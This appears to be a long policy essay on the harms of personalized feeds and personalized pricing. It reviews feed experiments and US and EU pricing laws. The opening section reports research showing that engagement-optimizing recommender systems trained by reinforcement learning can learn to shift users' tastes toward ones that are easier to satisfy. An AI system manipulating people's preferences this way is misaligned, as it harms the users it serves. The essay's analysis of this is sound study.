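Some platforms train their systems to maximize long-term engagement, usually with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that this gives these systems an incentive to change what people want, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

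Suppose a reader clicks on local news 50% of the time it is shown and on celebrity gossip 30% of the time, but ten visits of nothing but gossip would raise her click rate on gossip to 80%. Over ten visits, showing only local news earns five clicks and showing only gossip earns three. Over fifty visits, local news earns 25 and gossip earns 35, so a system that maximizes clicks over ten visits shows local news, and one that maximizes them over fifty shows gossip. In the glossiness model the user misjudged a product, but here her taste changes, and a system that only counts clicks treats the new taste as no worse than the old one.

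Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose tastes started out similar and gradually shifted toward ones the feed could satisfy more easily. Users with tastes in two parts of the possible range chose more predictably, so a system could engage them more. The table gives total engagement over a series of choices, judged first by users' tastes at the time and then by their initial tastes.

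| System | Judged by current tastes | Judged by starting tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The planning system got more engagement by choosing items that, on average, had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted system also changed users' tastes, but by less.

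This shows that the incentive exists and that a system can learn to act on it, but not that any platform's system does. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the planning system would act on the incentive, and they note that nobody had measured how often such manipulation happens in practice. People's tastes also change in ways they welcome. The simulation also didn't compare a personalized feed with a common one. Its users started out alike and the planning system led them to the same tastes, so a common feed that planned ahead might have had much the same effect.

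*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects outlasted the campaign by weeks. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the promoted content proved more popular than the algorithm had estimated, so the algorithm changed its later recommendations. The algorithm seems to have discovered a demand more than created one, but the campaign still increased the use it was meant to reduce.

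Users can try to correct a feed. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that TikTok's feed responds both to what people watch and to what they say they dislike. But the most effective way to object, marking a video "Not Interested", is hard to find in the app.

### Switching to a newest-first feed

In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with newest-first ones during the 2020 US election campaign. The switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

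*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why switching an algorithm off might reveal so little about its effects. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or its newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the newest-first feed, those switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching from the algorithm to the newest-first feed had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after it was turned off.

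Neither switch significantly affected hostility between parties or users' well-being. Changing a political opinion also doesn't in itself harm the person who changes it. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, and a common feed with the same tilt might have shifted opinions just as far.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They then asked the user about each tweet. The table shows how answers differed between the algorithm's tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers usually vary.

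| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or their equivalents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The algorithm did slightly better than a newest-first feed at showing people what they said they wanted, but it did worse on political content, where it showed them much angrier material.

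All three studies changed several things at once. A newest-first feed drops both the engagement goal and the individual predictions, and on X it also removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The extra anger could therefore come from ranking by engagement. A most-popular feed would also fill with angry posts if they drew the strongest average response.

### Changing the goal but not the personalization

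Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed with a different goal, choosing the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was still personalized, but it was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. The drawback was that the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

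Experiments on live feeds suggest the same thing. In one, described by The Decoder, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues altered the feeds of 1,256 American users of X in 2024 to reduce posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After ten days, users' feelings toward the other party had improved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, X and Reddit feeds over six months around the 2024 election. Of the 9,386 participants, a control group kept the platforms' own rankings and the rest got one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another also moved down insults and outrage. A third added news on topics that interested the user, so it used personalization for a different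 goal.

Together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues estimate that this gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People reported slightly more negative experiences, and their well-being didn't change detectably.

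A platform may still have a reason to keep the old goal. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced both the time people spent there and the number of ads they saw. A platform can also earn money from toxic posts in a common feed, so the incentive to show them doesn't depend on personalization.

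These experiments are good evidence that the optimization goal causes some of the hostility in feeds. They can't show how much personalization adds, because every group still had a personalized feed.

### Taking the personalization away

The largest test of removing personalization took place on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Kalra (*Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, 2025) gave two million users randomly chosen posts and left six million with the usual personalized feed. Over a month, the random feed reduced the time people spent on the platform by 35% and the number of toxic posts they viewed by 27%. Kalra defined toxic posts as political posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority, so many of the people they harmed would not have viewed them.

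The random feed had opposite effects on heavy and light viewers of toxic posts, which the averages conceal. Among people who had previously viewed the most toxic posts, those with the usual feed saw 38 in the month and those with the random feed saw about half as many. Among people who had viewed the fewest, the random feed raised the number from 10 to 13, so the personalized feed had been limiting their exposure, as it did for the gardener.

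A later summary, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026), attributes the overall drop mainly to heavy viewers using the platform less. Those users also reported spending more time on other apps, so some of the exposure may have moved there. When users with the random feed did see a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it. A survey found no difference in political attitudes. Over a month, the algorithm seems to have served an existing taste for toxic posts more than it created one. But the random feed lacked both personalization and an engagement goal, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personalization.

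Studies that use TikTok's own settings may come closer, because TikTok still selects the videos when personalization is off, possibly to hold attention. European Union law gives users the right to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, tested turning personalization off in a two-week experiment with 612 people. Problematic use fell, but mental health and political polarization didn't measurably change.

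*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users through a week with the normal feed, then a week with a less personalized one. In the second week they used TikTok less and controlled their use better, but they also enjoyed it less. Everyone had the two feeds in the same order, so something else about the second week could have contributed to these changes.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a similar result from a four-week experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. People who turned personalization off used the app less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. People who gave up Douyin for the four weeks did not use it less afterwards, and their mental health was worse.

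Overuse is therefore the best-supported harm from feed personalization itself. The evidence is still ambiguous, because any change that makes an app duller will also make it easier to stop using, and some of the time saved was time people had been enjoying.

The experiment that found no effect on mental health may have been too small to detect one. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened when people left the platforms entirely for six weeks before the 2020 election. Compared with people who left for only the first week, those who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who stayed off Instagram improved by 0.041. An experiment with 612 people would probably miss an effect of that size or smaller from changing the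 feed. The average may also hide larger effects in some groups. Exploratory results suggest that the Instagram improvement came from women under 25.

### What people gain from personalization

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment that best separates the effect of personalization from the effect of the goal. In 2019, Spotify showed ten podcast suggestions to each of 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. One group saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country. The other saw ten that an algorithm had chosen mainly from each person's music history. The only goal in both cases was to increase podcast listening.

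The individual suggestions increased listening by 28.9%. The gain came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer. Among people who listened, each person's choice of subjects was 11.5% less diverse by a standard measure, while listeners differed more from one another. Holtz and colleagues caution that the 11.5% figure compares only people who chose to listen, so it may partly reflect who those people were. A narrower range is also not necessarily a loss for someone who has just found a favourite subject.

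In a similar study of Netflix, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimate that recommendations increase viewing mostly by matching titles to people rather than by displaying titles prominently. Moderately popular titles gain the most, presumably because viewers find the hits without help and few people want the most obscure titles. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

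*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) found that personalized recommendations on a news site could draw more engagement than an editor's selection. Personal data helped much more than data about readers in general, but additional personal data soon helped less. A site might therefore get much of the benefit without keeping a long record of each reader.

More listening, viewing or clicking doesn't prove that people are better off. Two findings are more direct evidence that personalization benefits them. People enjoyed TikTok less when its feed was less personalized, and the lightest viewers in Kalra's study saw fewer toxic posts with the usual feed.

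### Varying the goal and the personalization separately

An experiment that could separate the two causes would randomly assign people to four feeds drawn from the same pool of posts:

| Goal | Common feed | Personalized feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Posts with the highest average engagement | Posts this person is most likely to engage with |
| What users say they value | Posts with the highest average rating | Posts this person is likely to rate most highly |

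Suppose the researchers measured how many minutes a day people later regretted spending on the feed. When the goal was engagement, suppose they found 12 minutes for the common feed and 18 for the personalized one, and when the goal was what users value, 7 and 5. A ban on personalized feeds would then cut regretted time by six minutes a day on platforms that optimize for engagement, but add two minutes on platforms that optimize for what users value.

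The studies cover only parts of this table. Spotify's experiment and Yahoo's earlier test of news recommendations roughly compared the two feeds in the top row, but neither measured harm. Milli and colleagues' simulation compared the two personalized feeds, and the browser-extension experiments also varied the goal within a personalized feed. Newest-first and random feeds fall outside the table because they pursue neither goal. The evidence that engagement ranking promotes anger is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that personalization does.

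Short videos would suit such an experiment better than posts from friends, which a common feed can't sensibly show to everyone. The researchers should include new users, since Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that a person's earlier feed can keep influencing them through the accounts they follow. They should also track participants' use of other apps, in case people take the same habits there, and recruit enough people at particular risk, such as those who already struggle to stop scrolling, to measure their results separately.

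Even then, changing the feeds of a few users would miss an important effect on what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts spread, and gradually change what they produce for everyone. A common feed rewards whatever appeals to the largest audience, while a personalized feed can also reward a video that appeals strongly to a few. To compare those effects, a platform would have to change the feed for a whole country or language community, including the people who make the posts.

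## Laws that apply because something is personalized

Legislators have paid particular attention to personalized prices, although nobody knows how common they are. Some laws require sellers to tell buyers when they have used personal data to set a price, and others ban the practice. These laws generally apply whether or not the buyer ends up worse off. They put the rule reading into practice by covering harmless cases in order to reach harmful ones.

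### Telling the buyer

Since May 2022, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers, before they commit to a purchase, if automated decision-making has personalized the price. The duty doesn't cover prices that change only with demand. Sellers don't have to explain which data they used or whether the data raised the price. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that EU data protection law already went further, and that the most controversial forms of personalized pricing require the customer's prior consent as well as a notice. In 2021 they saw no sign that companies were giving notice or asking for consent. Almost 80% of the Dutch adults in their first survey thought online shops should have to inform customers about such pricing.

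New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. It requires a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display this sentence near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) explains how far the duty extends. Personal data include anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. The law exempts insurers, some financial institutions, and discounts for existing subscribers. Ride companies also don't have to display the notice when they use location data to calculate a fare from distance and time.

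Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and she must first send the business a letter that gives it time to comply. If the business still doesn't comply, she can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. A business that expects a warning before any penalty has less reason to comply early.

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025, arguing that the notice violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October. He applied a lenient test that the Supreme Court set out in 1985 for factual, uncontroversial commercial notices. Such a notice must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Rakoff reasoned that shops have to display the sentence only when it is true, and that they can add that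 their algorithms save customers money.

In its appeal, the National Retail Federation (2026) argues that a true sentence can still mislead. It says customers may think "personal data" means medical records when the shop knows only what they bought there before, or may assume the algorithm raised the price when the federation's members mostly use data to offer discounts. Rakoff had called such predictions speculative and pointed out that giving a promotion to only some customers is a form of price discrimination.

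Both sides have a point, because the notice is accurate but doesn't tell shoppers what they would most like to know, which is whether their price is higher or lower than other people's. Suppose a shop uses personal data to charge some customers €12 for a lamp and others €9, and shows them all the same notice. A customer charged €9 may walk away from a bargain, and one charged €12 may assume she is getting a discount.

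### The FTC's draft policy

The FTC asks for a fuller explanation in the draft policy it published on 19 August 2026. Congress hasn't given the agency the power to ban personalized pricing outright, so the FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

Its argument about deception is that people who look at a shelf label or a product page reasonably expect everyone else there at the time to see the same price. A seller who personalizes the price without telling them therefore misleads them by omission. The omission matters because a buyer who knew could browse privately, try another shop or decide not to buy.

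A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it passes a test with three parts:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. A higher price may qualify.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury. They may be unable to avoid a higher price if the seller hides the reason for it.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The FTC argues that sellers can provide any benefits of personalized pricing without concealing it.

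Because of the last step, the FTC doesn't have to decide whether personalized pricing does more good than harm. It only has to weigh the benefits of secrecy, which are much harder to defend.

The FTC wants sellers to disclose three things clearly:

- that the price is personalized;
- the basis for personalizing it, such as an estimate of what the customer would pay;
- the types of data used, such as earlier purchases from the same shop through the same account.

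Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. The FTC compares this duty to credit reporting law, which requires a lender that charges someone more because of a credit report to notify them, so that they can correct any errors. But the three items don't include the price other customers are paying, so a shopper could receive the full explanation and still not know whether to look elsewhere.

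The FTC gives five more examples of pricing that would raise concerns without adequate disclosure, besides the hotel that charges mourners more and the retailer that charges more in its own car park. A food delivery company charges more to people who seem unable to leave home. A grocer charges more for milk to households with several children. A ride company charges more to users who don't have a rival's app, or to someone travelling to hospital in an apparent emergency. A retailer charges a recent victim of crime more for security cameras.

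All seven examples involve higher prices, and most involve people with an urgent need or few alternatives. A notice may help these people least, since someone having a heart attack won't compare fares after learning that the ride company has detected the emergency. In a footnote, the FTC declines to say whether some personalized pricing is unfair even when the seller fully discloses it, so the draft leaves the most troubling cases undecided.

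The duty also depends on what buyers expect. The FTC accepts that insurance and credit prices have to vary with a customer's risk, and its draft applies where people reasonably expect prices not to depend on their data. If personalized grocery prices became common and well known, shoppers might stop expecting uniform ones, and it would be harder to argue that personalized prices deceive them. The draft isn't binding, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that the seller broke an existing law.

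### Do notices change what people buy?

Hedges (2026) argued in August testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that markets work well only if consumers can compare prices and switch to a better offer, and called surveillance pricing "intrinsically opaque". Notices could help if they prompted people to compare prices.

The OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* reports a laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile that tested this. According to ESRI, an Irish research institute, participants first did a task revealing personal information that might affect their willingness to pay. They then shopped in a simulated online store, where they could buy equivalent items from two retailers on separate tabs. Some of the purchases were real.

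The notices did little to help participants recognize or understand personalized pricing, and the experiment could not confirm any effect on what they bought. This is discouraging for the EU and New York laws, because participants could reach another shop with a click, and comparing prices usually takes more effort outside a laboratory.

More detailed notices seem to have a larger effect. *Consumer Responses to eXplainable AI for Personalised Dynamic Pricing Algorithms* reports five studies with 1,675 participants. People were less willing to buy when they learned which personal facts the system had used than when they saw only a disclaimer that AI had set the price. They felt the seller was exploiting their data.

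This supports the FTC's preference for explaining the basis and the data. But a drop in sales doesn't show that people made better choices. A customer who resents the use of her data may turn down a price lower than everyone else's.

Buyers who understand the system can also try to influence it. Porat's *Bargaining with Algorithms* argues that personalized pricing gives consumers a new way to bargain. In Porat's experiment, an algorithm repeatedly offered people a $10 gift card at a price based on their earlier decisions. Someone could refuse an early offer in the hope of a cheaper one later. Not everyone will think of this, and *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023) concludes that transparency rules and consumer education could each do harm if adopted without the other.

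These experiments study buyers, but a notice may affect sellers most. Several members of the National Retail Federation told the court they feared the notice would put customers off. A shop with that fear can avoid the notice by charging everyone the same price. If shops do this, a disclosure law would work partly as a ban on personalized pricing, even if few customers read the notices.

### From notices to bans

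Maryland was the first state to ban personalized pricing, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*. Since 1 October 2026, food retailers there may not use personal data to set individual prices. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the law also covers delivery services. Connecticut followed with a similar ban and requires retailers to label a price if an automated system used personal data to raise it.

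New Jersey has banned surveillance pricing for groceries and lets customers sue, according to EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. EPIC is a privacy group that campaigned for the New York City bill. Its November list of states with bans omits Colorado, although Colorado's legislature passed a bill in the spring.

Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that Seattle's ban on surveillance pricing became law in October 2026. New York's state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June, and New York City's council passed its own bill on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the council's vote, but as of mid-November he had not signed the city bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the state bill.

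| | State disclosure law | One Fair Price Act | New York City bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in mid-November 2026 | In force | Awaiting the governor | Awaiting the mayor |
| Main rule | Label prices that an algorithm sets using personal data | Don't use personal data to set individual prices | Don't use an algorithm and personal data to offer people different prices for the same thing |
| Main exceptions | Insurers, some financial institutions, subscriber discounts, ride distance and time | Genuine discounts, including loyalty schemes, coupons, and offers for veterans and older people | Genuine, transparent discounts, including loyalty schemes and offers for veterans and students |
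| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per violation | $5,000 at first, then $20,000 or the profit from the violation, whichever is greater | $1,000 per violation |
| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general | City consumer department |

Governor Hochul has until 31 December to act on the One Fair Price Act. Smalley reports that supporters worry she could weaken it even if she signs, because New York governors can negotiate or impose changes to bills after they pass. Legislators had already removed a provision that would have let customers sue.

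The Act would ban personalized pricing and replace New York's notice about personal data. It would allow dynamic pricing, but businesses whose algorithms change prices more than once a day would have to disclose how often prices may change and what affects them. This duty does not depend on personalization.

The existing disclosure law exempts financial institutions, which is harder to defend than it looks. A lender has a good reason to charge a risky borrower more, but the exemption depends on the type of business, not on its reason for charging more. Heidhues and Kőszegi's imaginary bank, which raises overdraft fees for customers who don't expect to pay them, would probably not have to display the notice. Rakoff accepted the exemption because banks and insurers already have their own regulators.

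Bans may also be harder to defend in court than notices. In September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law that stopped landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* explains that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech. The state therefore had to show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goal, a stricter test than the one Rakoff applied to the price notice.

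Devlin thinks the One Fair Price Act could face the same challenge. Caproni called her decision a "close call", and it concerned a law against coordination between landlords, so it doesn't settle how courts would treat a ban on personalized prices. But if other judges follow her, legislators will have to show why a ban is a sensible way to protect buyers.

### The same prices, described as a discount

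Most of these bans allow discounts, which can have the same effect as surcharges. The shop in the earlier example could advertise its lamp at €9 and use personal data to add €3 for some customers, or advertise it at €12 and use the same data to take €3 off for everyone else. Either way, the same people pay €9 and the same people pay €12. A law that forbids only personal surcharges would therefore change the advertised price without changing what anyone pays.

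Whether the €3 is a surcharge or a discount depends on the price the shop would set if it had to charge everyone the same. Suppose it has 100 customers, some willing to pay up to €9 and the rest up to €12, and the lamps cost nothing to make.

| Customers who would pay €12 | Customers who would pay only €9 | Revenue at €9 for all | Revenue at €12 for all | Revenue with personal prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
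| 40 | 60 | €900 | €480 | €1,020 |
| 80 | 20 | €900 | €960 | €1,140 |

With 40 customers willing to pay €12, the best single price is €9. Under personal pricing, those 40 people pay €3 more each, and the others gain nothing because they would have paid €9 anyway. With 80 such customers, the best single price is €12. Personal pricing then leaves them no worse off and lets another 20 people buy a lamp.

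The shop could advertise a €12 lamp with €3 off in both markets, and a regulator who saw only the two prices couldn't tell the markets apart. The discount lowers the price below the uniform price only if more than 75 of the 100 customers would pay €12. To check this, the regulator would have to estimate demand, which is the kind of inquiry a simple ban is supposed to avoid.

The federation's defence that its members generally don't raise prices above the baseline has the same problem. It can be true even if a shop's baseline is higher than the price it would charge everyone under a ban. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that missing out on a discount resembles paying a premium, which may be why about 65% of the people they surveyed still disapproved of personalized pricing when it was described as a discount.

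There are limits to how far a shop can exploit this. Presenting €12 as the ordinary price may be deceptive if almost nobody pays it. A high advertised price also drives some customers away before they receive their discount, although an app that recognizes them can show the lower price immediately. And other customers can at least learn from an advertised discount that a lower price exists, which they couldn't learn from a hidden surcharge.

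The wording of the exception therefore matters, because an exception that covered all loyalty schemes and coupons would leave little of the ban in place. If a shop publishes the terms of a student discount, anyone can check whether they qualify, and the shop can't choose which students get it. The same is true of a loyalty scheme that gives every member a free coffee after ten purchases. But if an algorithm chooses a different coupon for each member, the shop can advertise €12 to everyone and decide who really pays it. The requirement in New York City's bill that discounts be genuine and transparent could prevent this, but only if the city interprets it strictly.

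### Which data make a price personal?

Location-based pricing is hard to classify. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that the council cited Target's location-based television prices. A phone's location is clearly personal data under New York's broad definition, but MultiState notes that state bills commonly exempt price differences based on geography or operating costs.

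A better test would be why location affects the price. A shop that charges extra to deliver to a remote farm may only be covering its costs. Staples charged more where customers had no competing shop nearby, which had more to do with their lack of alternatives than with its costs. Both prices depend on an address, so a law would treat them the same way whether it exempted all location-based pricing or none of it.

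A seller could also divide its customers into a thousand small segments by neighbourhood, device and past purchases, then claim that it charges group prices, not individual ones. New York's definition largely deals with this because it covers data linked to a device, even if the seller never learns who owns it. But such a broad definition also covers a small shop that sends a discount to anyone who has bought its insect repellent before.

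Some practices with similar effects fall outside these laws. Randomly assigned test prices, which Instacart said it used, would not count as personalized. A law that applies only to algorithms would not cover the truck dealers in Texas who judged customers by talking to them. The New York Attorney General cites a BBC report that the travel site Orbitz offered Mac users more costly hotels. A ban on personalized prices also wouldn't stop a site from showing some users the expensive rooms first, if each room cost the same for everyone.

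### Is a clear line easier to enforce?

Supporters can reply that every law has awkward cases, and that proving a seller used personal data is easier than proving the seller harmed someone. Under New York City's bill, an investigator would need to show that an algorithm used personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. A test of harm might also require working out what the uniform price would have been, what the product was worth to each buyer, and whether other customers' savings made up for the loss. The studies of ZipRecruiter, Liftago and the Texas truck dealers needed experiments or detailed models to answer even some of these questions.

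This is the best argument for using personalization as the trigger, but it holds only if investigators can see the seller's records. An outsider who finds two prices usually can't tell what caused the difference, as the investigations of Instacart and Uber showed. Regulators can demand more information. In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer detailed questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to Smalley.

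The One Fair Price Act could simplify such investigations because it also bans collecting, keeping or sharing personal data for this kind of pricing. An inspector could check whether a company's pricing software has access to customer profiles before comparing any prices. But if the company says it uses the profiles only for permitted discounts, the inspector has to decide whether the discounts are genuine, and may again have to work out what the company would otherwise have charged.

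Penalties for each sale can partly make up for the difficulty of detecting violations. If a shop gains $3 from a hidden surcharge and risks a $1,000 fine, the surcharge stops being profitable once the city catches and fines more than about one such sale in 333. The state's disclosure law is a weaker deterrent because a business can avoid a penalty by complying after the attorney general's letter. Regulators have also had some success without bans. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by California prosecutors over its location-based prices.

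Legislators have to weigh these advantages against the lower prices that a strict ban would remove. In both the ZipRecruiter and Liftago simulations, personalization gave more than 60% of customers a better offer, although customers as a whole were worse off. Those customers who would have received better offers might reasonably object to a ban. Allowing every kind of discount would protect them, but would also let sellers present surcharges as discounts.

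Limiting a ban on personalized pricing to food, as Maryland has done, leaves legislators less to get right, and higher prices for necessities are especially hard on poor households. But personalized pricing may do more damage in other markets, because competition between grocers with similar data could protect shoppers, as in Rhodes and Zhou's model.

Allowing only discounts with published terms that any customer can check seems a reasonable compromise. Students, older people and regular customers could keep their lower prices, but shops could not quietly raise or lower prices for chosen individuals. The single mother in Wagener's example would therefore lose her tailored discount on chicken unless the shop offered it to everyone in her position.

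## Laws that apply because of harm, vulnerability or design

Legislators can also regulate a practice based on the harm it does, the people it affects or the design it uses. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, combines these approaches. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and add new rules for digital markets. It lists "unfair personalisation" as one of several problems, alongside dark patterns and addictive design.

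The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reviews the draft article by article. Under the draft, the Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in some cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text, which would apply a year after it enters into force.

| Article | Subject | Main rule | Depends on personal data? |
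|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Websites and apps | No designs likely to deceive or manipulate | No |
| 12 | Advertising | No profiled ads for known minors, and none that use sensitive data | Yes |
| 13 | Prices | No profiled prices likely to harm known minors or vulnerable people | Yes |
| 15 | Paid random rewards in games | Publish the odds, offer an off switch and don't sell to minors | No |
| 17 | Addictive features | Offer an off switch | No |
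| 26 | AI agents that buy things | Disclose conflicts of interest and ask before buying | No |

### Deceptive design

Article 10 bans online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has a similar rule, but it covers only platforms and leaves out practices that older consumer and data protection laws already govern. Article 10 would apply to every trader with a website or app.

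An annex lists designs that would always be illegal. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, counts ten, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. She thinks many of these practices were already illegal, but regulators achieved little while they had to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time.

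Article 10 could cover the fees StubHub revealed late in the purchase and the dark patterns in the experiments described earlier, which worked without personal data. It treats a fake countdown timer the same whether a shop shows it to all 100 customers or only to the 30 who hurry.

EU consumer law may work less well against a design that affects only a few people, because it traditionally judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (quoted by the law firm Osborne Clarke). If a system finds a layout that confuses one exhausted customer, the same layout might not fool an average consumer. BEUC, Europe's federation of consumer groups, asked the EU in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to change the definition to reflect every consumer's potential vulnerability online.

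### Who counts as vulnerable

Authorities can already judge a practice from the viewpoint of vulnerable people if it targets them. Article 5(3) of the draft would define vulnerability by disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances.

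Requiring the circumstance to be serious could still exclude many people. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. A guest travelling to a parent's funeral would probably qualify as vulnerable, but the rushed parent buying infant formula in the FTC staff's example probably would not, even though a pricing system could profit from both situations.

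The draft doesn't protect vulnerable adults consistently either. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a critique for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Meineck (2026) notes that these adults get special protection from personalized prices but not from *loot boxes*, random virtual prizes that players pay for. Like slot machines, loot boxes can do harm without using personal data.

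### What the trader has to know

Article 13 bans personalized prices only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The trader uses profiling to set the price.
2. The way it does so is reasonably likely to cause harm.
3. The buyer is a minor or vulnerable.
4. The trader knows this "with reasonable certainty".

Traders don't have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog concludes that this exemption and the knowledge test make the bans narrower than the headlines suggest. The knowledge test also applies to minors under Article 12. The draft leaves age checks to a separate proposal on children's online safety, the EU KIDS Act.

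A seller can profit by exploiting customers it only suspects are vulnerable. Suppose a shop's software identifies 1,000 customers and estimates that 60% of them are in serious financial trouble and can't shop around. Those 600 would each pay a €10 surcharge. The other 400 would leave, and the shop would lose €8 of profit on each. The surcharge would bring in €6,000 and lose €3,200, and it would be profitable as long as more than about 44% of the customers were in trouble. But a 60% chance that any one of them is vulnerable probably doesn't amount to reasonable certainty.

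The shop may not even suspect anything if its system set prices by trial and error, like the one that identified which bank customers would pay overdraft fees. An investigator would then have to argue that the pricing pattern was so obvious that the shop must have understood it. A shop that avoids studying its own results would be in a stronger position than one that checks them for harm.

For everyone else, personalized prices would stay legal. Meineck objects that companies could still charge people more because they look wealthy, and would prefer a ban on all surcharges based on tracking and profiles. Bar-Gill's distinction between preferences and mistakes suggests another gap. A well-informed adult who overestimates a product's value isn't vulnerable under the draft's definition, so Article 13 wouldn't stop a seller from charging her more because of that mistake.

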